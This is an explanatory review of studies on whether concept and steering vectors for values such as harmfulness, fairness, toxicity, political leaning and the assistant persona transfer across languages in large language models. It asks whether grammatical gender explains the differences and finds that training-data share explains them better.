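When a debiasing method works in English but not in German, the cause may be German grammar or something more general. Comparing representations of truth and harm across languages can help distinguish these causes, because grammatical gender has no obvious connection with whether an answer is true or a request is harmful. If the directions for truth and harm also differ between languages, grammatical gender is unlikely to be the main obstacle to transfer.

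*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of this kind. It covered seven values, 16 languages and three families of models. LLaMA2's training text was about 90% English, Qwen's was mainly English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ's was more balanced, with 30% English. The researchers created the test material by running English datasets through Google Translate.

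### Seven values in 16 languages

For each value, the researchers collected pairs of texts, such as a harmless and a harmful instruction. They recorded the model's activation at the last token of each text and averaged the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

Here rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are the activations for the positive and negative text in pair i, and N is the number of pairs. This gives one concept vector v for each value, language and layer. To test a vector, they counted how often the positive text in new pairs had the higher score (v·r⁺ > v·r⁻), where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

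The table shows the accuracy of each language's own vector, averaged over all 16 languages, for two models of about 7 billion parameters.

| Value | What each pair contrasts | LLaMA2 | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Harmless and harmful instructions | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Toxicity | Ordinary and abusive web text | 90.2% | 85.3% |
| Deontology | Reasonable and unreasonable duties or excuses | 82.3% | 82.1% |
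| Truthfulness | Correct and incorrect answers | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Commonsense morality | Acceptable and wrong actions | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Utilitarianism | More and less pleasant situations | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Fairness | Sentences that defy or fit a stereotype | 66.3% | 70.0% |

Scores for harmfulness are almost perfect, with 94.2% even in Chichewa, a southern African language not listed in LLaMA2's training data. However, a vector could separate the harmful and harmless instructions by topic or style, because the two instructions in a pair are otherwise unrelated. In one pair, the harmless instruction is about customer segments and the harmful one is about exploiting software. The fairness pairs differ much less, so their lower scores are more informative.

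Xu and colleagues also report the accuracy of the best layer for each test. With dozens of layers to choose from, the best one may score a few points above 50% by luck, so scores in the mid-50s are weak evidence that a model represents a value.

### Fairness and gender systems

The fairness pairs come from StereoSet and mix stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. In one pair, a mother does yard work in one sentence and cooks in the kitchen in the other. Both sentences are about a woman, so feminine agreement in a Spanish translation would not help distinguish them.

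Averaging over stereotypes about both sexes should mostly cancel links such as the one between cooking and women, so the resulting vector is not a gender direction. A vector that relied on that link would misclassify a sentence about a man who cooks, since he defies the stereotype. The resulting vector could represent fairness, but it could also represent how predictable a sentence is, because text that fits a stereotype is usually less surprising.

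The next table groups the 16 languages by gender system and gives each group's average fairness accuracy. "Absent" means the languages are not listed in the model's training data.

| Gender system | Languages | LLaMA2 | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns only | English | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Masculine and feminine nouns | French, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan | 70.5% | 74.3% |
| Sex-based, assigned mostly by meaning | Tamil, Telugu | 57.3% (absent) | 69.9% |
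| Noun classes not based on sex | Swahili, Chichewa | 57.9% (absent) | 67.7% |
| None | Chinese, Vietnamese, Indonesian | 67.0% | 73.8% |
| None | Japanese, Korean, Finnish, Hungarian | 67.1% | 62.7% (absent) |

Gender system is confounded with language family here. All four languages with only masculine and feminine nouns are Romance, Tamil and Telugu are both Dravidian, and Swahili and Chichewa are both Bantu. Gender system is also confounded with the amount of training data, since the Dravidian and Bantu languages have little or no text in either model's training data. In LLaMA2, the Romance languages score 3.5 points higher than the genderless ones. This could be due to their gender system or to the vocabulary and script they share with English.

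BLOOMZ helps separate the effect of grammar from that of training data, because it was trained on some genderless languages and not others. Chinese, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which it was trained on, score within a point of the Romance languages. The four genderless languages it was not trained on score 11 points lower. Tamil and Telugu score far below the genderless languages in LLaMA2, which was not trained on either, but above those four in BLOOMZ, which was trained on both. Their grammar is the same in both models, so training data explains the results much better than gender does.

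These scores come from vectors built and tested in the same language. Xu and colleagues report transfer only as averages over all seven values, so the study doesn't show how well fairness transfers.

### Similarity and one-way transfer

The researchers compared languages by calculating the cosine between the two languages' vectors for the same value. Between English and French, it was 0.92 to 0.95, depending on the model. Vectors for different values had cosines of 0.44 to 0.54 across the two languages, so about 0.5 is a more useful baseline than zero. These cosines may be above zero because the different values share a general contrast between good and bad.

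In LLaMA2, English differed somewhat from the other languages, which were more similar to one another. In BLOOMZ, Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa were the least similar to the rest, though Tamil was very similar to Telugu, and Swahili to Chichewa.

Overall, similarity between vectors had almost no correlation with how closely two languages are related (−0.04 in LLaMA2 and 0.16 in BLOOMZ). Xu and colleagues then split the language pairs by whether they included a high-resource language, and averaged the correlations within the two groups. The correlation with family relationship rose to 0.77 in LLaMA2 and 0.36 in BLOOMZ, and the correlation with similar syntax to 0.63 and 0.52. They conclude that unequal amounts of training text distort the natural relationships between languages.

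In the published similarity maps, any effect of gender system can't be separated from the effects of language family and amount of training text. Tamil and Telugu share a family, a script type, a low share of the training text and a similar gender system, and any of these could explain why their vectors are alike. One pattern hints that gender is not the main factor. In LLaMA2, English vectors are closer to those of the Romance languages than to those of the genderless languages, even though English, like Finnish and Chinese, has no gendered nouns.

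For transfer, the researchers used one language's vector to classify pairs in another. They counted this as a success only if the borrowed vector did at least as well as the target language's own:

accuracy (source → target) ≥ accuracy (target → target)

In LLaMA2 and Qwen, transfer mostly went one way, from the dominant languages to the others. Among eight languages that both LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ were trained on, no other language's vector matched the English one on English text in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, while 85% of attempts to transfer to Indonesian succeeded. BLOOMZ was more balanced, and all seven other languages' vectors did at least as well on English as the English vector, so English is not always the best source.

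This criterion favours transfer into languages whose own vectors perform poorly. Suppose an English vector classifies 70% of pairs correctly in both French and Indonesian. If the French vector scores 75% and the Indonesian one 68%, only the transfer to Indonesian counts as a success, although the English vector worked equally well in both languages. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that a better-performing source often fails to transfer, so a weak target is not enough for success. Weak targets could still account for much of the one-way pattern.

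They tested steering only for harmfulness and only in LLaMA2. On average, a vector from English changed the model's responses to harmful requests in 11 other languages nearly as much as vectors from those languages did. These are the four Romance languages and seven with no grammatical gender, so a difference in gender system did not prevent steering, at least for harm. Ivanova (2026) finds in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that how well refusal transfers depends on how effective safety training was in the source language.

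### Political opinions

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards political neutrality in over 30 languages. The models responded to 62 statements per language from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social issues. The researchers scored each response from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian).

They compared two ways of steering. Steering Vector Ensembles (SVE) combine directions from several layers, separately for each language. Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering (CLAS) first rotates each language's activations to match the English ones, then applies a single direction to all languages:

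v = (1/L) Σ (h_neutral − h_biased)

Here L is the number of languages, and the h terms are activations for neutral and biased responses. CLAS also steers less when the model is uncertain about its next word. The paper's formula subtracts v from the activation, which would push the model away from neutrality, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

The table shows average scores before and after steering for some of the languages with the strongest initial leanings.

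| Language | Gender system | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Masculine and feminine | −2.49 | −0.78 | 31% |
| Arabic | Masculine and feminine | −1.55 | −0.52 | 34% |
| Polish | Masculine, feminine and neuter | −1.31 | −0.47 | 36% |
| Persian | None | −2.17 | −0.68 | 32% |
| Thai | None | 1.36 | 0.46 | 34% |
| Zulu | Noun classes | 2.62 | 0.90 | 34% |
| Xhosa | Noun classes | 2.02 | 0.73 | 36% |

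The scores fell to about a third of their original values in every language, with no sign that the gender system made a difference. As with the debiasing scores, a score near zero doesn't prove that the model became neutral, because a model that agreed and disagreed at random would also score near zero. The quality checks wouldn't reveal random opinions, since they measured only length, coherence and variety of vocabulary.

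Nadeem and colleagues write that SVE "demonstrates sharper drops in morphologically complex languages", those whose words take many different forms. This would matter here because gender agreement is one source of such forms. But the remark is based on a figure that compares Western with Asian languages and doesn't measure morphology. The paper's Asian languages include Thai and Vietnamese, whose words hardly change form, while its Western languages include Polish and Russian, whose words change a great deal. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same weakness as a problem of low-resource Asian languages, which fits the comparison better. Even if morphology does have an effect, gender need not be involved, since Finnish words have many endings and none mark gender.

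The success of CLAS is also limited evidence that the languages share a direction. If the political direction is (1, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Persian, the cosine between them is 0, but rotating the Persian activations by 90 degrees makes the two coincide. CLAS can therefore work even if the original directions have nothing in common, as long as the researcher has text in each language to fit the rotation. Its advantage over SVE might also come from adjusting the steering strength, because the comparison changes both the rotation and the strength.

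### Toxicity

Some of the strongest evidence for transfer comes from training models not to write abusive text. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one text over another.

They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations for each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. This drop was proportionally smaller, probably because the training method changed less than 2% of Llama 3's parameters. Every model's output also became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure.

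Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Gender systems don't explain this division, because Hindi, Arabic and Czech have gendered nouns, as Spanish and German do, while Korean has no grammatical gender. The four languages that improved least also had the least training text of the 17. A better predictor was how reliably mGPT's activations matched a sentence with its English translation, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity.

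Li and colleagues traced the effect to individual neurons. They trained a probe on English comments, looked for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe, and kept the 36 that were active when mGPT continued toxic prompts. Turning down these 36 neurons, out of nearly 200,000, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English preference tuning also lowered their activity in all the languages, which helps explain why the tuning's effect transferred.

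One of these neurons promotes words for women and girls in many languages, along with "femenino" and "féminin", the Spanish and French words for "feminine". Li and colleagues group it with sexual content, presumably because much of the abusive text in the training data is about women. Turning it down might make a model less abusive, but it might also make the model less likely to mention women at all. Li and colleagues measured toxicity, fluency and variety, which would not reveal such a change. Counting references to women and men in the model's neutral writing, before and after turning the neuron down, would show whether it happens.

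A later experiment had more mixed results. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, fine-tuned models on just 300 neutral sentences in one language, without any toxic examples to avoid. The table shows how far toxicity fell in Aya-expanse-8B from starting levels of 19 to 30 points, depending on the language. Negative numbers are increases.

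| Training language | Reduction in the same language | Average reduction in seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| German | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Arabic | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| English | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Chinese | not tested | −8.2 |
| Hindi | −12.7 | −9.6 |

When training in a language reduced toxicity in that language, it also reduced toxicity in others. Training in Spanish reduced toxicity in German by 16.8 points, more than training in German did. Training in English or Hindi made the model more toxic even in the training language, so the poor results in other languages don't show a failure of transfer.

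Beniwal and colleagues conclude that training in Indo-European languages works better than training in others, and suggest that script and the amount of pretraining text are the main reasons. But Hindi is Indo-European and had the worst result in this model, well below Arabic. Beniwal and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, that complex morphology may influence transfer. Spanish and Hindi both have masculine and feminine nouns but are at opposite ends of the table, so a language's gender system predicts little here either.

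Preference tuning trains a model on a direct contrast between toxic and harmless text, which may be why English worked so much better for Li and colleagues. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that the transfer of preference tuning varies with the amount of text in a language and how well its representations align with those of other languages. It also points out that communities disagree about what is toxic. A word that one group finds offensive may be harmless or reclaimed in another, so even perfect transfer from English could suppress acceptable speech elsewhere.

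### Morality, emotion and persona

Research on moral directions across languages has barely begun. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists the transfer of its steering vectors to other languages as future work. One exception is *Same Values, Different Languages?*, whose Chinese value vectors worked in five other languages.

Some evidence comes from *MET* (2026), which trained a small model on moral reasoning in one of six languages at a time and tested it in all six. Training in either Korean, which has no grammatical gender, or Hindi, which does, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean slightly lowered the Chinese score, although neither language has grammatical gender and the two cultures have much in common. The paper attributes the pattern to word order, since Korean and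 Hindi both put the verb last. With so few languages, this explanation rests on a single pair. Still, the results show that a shared gender system was neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

Emotions appear easier to steer. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) changed which emotion three models perceived in a text, and for most emotions, the models perceived the intended one over 85% of the time. Steering worked particularly well in French, German and Italian, and well for many emotions in Hindi. All four languages have grammatical gender, so we can't tell from these results whether gender makes a difference.

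The widest comparison is of the assistant persona, the helpful character that chatbots present by default. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the persona's direction in Qwen3-32B's activations for each of 31 languages. They took the model's average activation when it answered normally and subtracted its average activation when it played roles such as an alien or a soldier.

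The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Measurement noise explains only part of these differences from English, because the directions from two separate runs in the same language had a cosine of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili. Similarity to English rose with a language's share of web text (correlation 0.774). Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.621 despite its large share.

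Steering depended less on which language the direction came from. In nine languages, steering towards the assistant persona reduced harmful answers to test prompts from 51% to 23%. A language's own direction generally worked slightly better than the English one, but the significant differences were only about two percentage points. This fits the earlier argument that steering needs only a partly shared direction.

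A threshold set in English transferred much worse. One proposed safeguard intervenes whenever an activation falls too far from the assistant persona along the English direction. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state was beyond the English threshold, so the safeguard would intervene even when nothing was wrong. A developer who reuses an English direction may therefore still have to recalibrate the threshold for each language.

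Yoo and colleagues checked whether similar vocabulary could explain the closeness to English, and found that vocabulary similarity was no longer a significant predictor once they accounted for the share of web text. They did not examine grammar, but their sample includes languages that could help separate the effect of grammatical gender from the effects of language family and resources. Hindi and Bengali are related and both fall in the study's medium-resource group, but Hindi has masculine and feminine nouns while Bengali has no grammatical gender. If a fairness direction from Spanish worked clearly better in Hindi than in Bengali, and a truthfulness direction worked equally well in both, grammatical gender would be a plausible cause of the difference.
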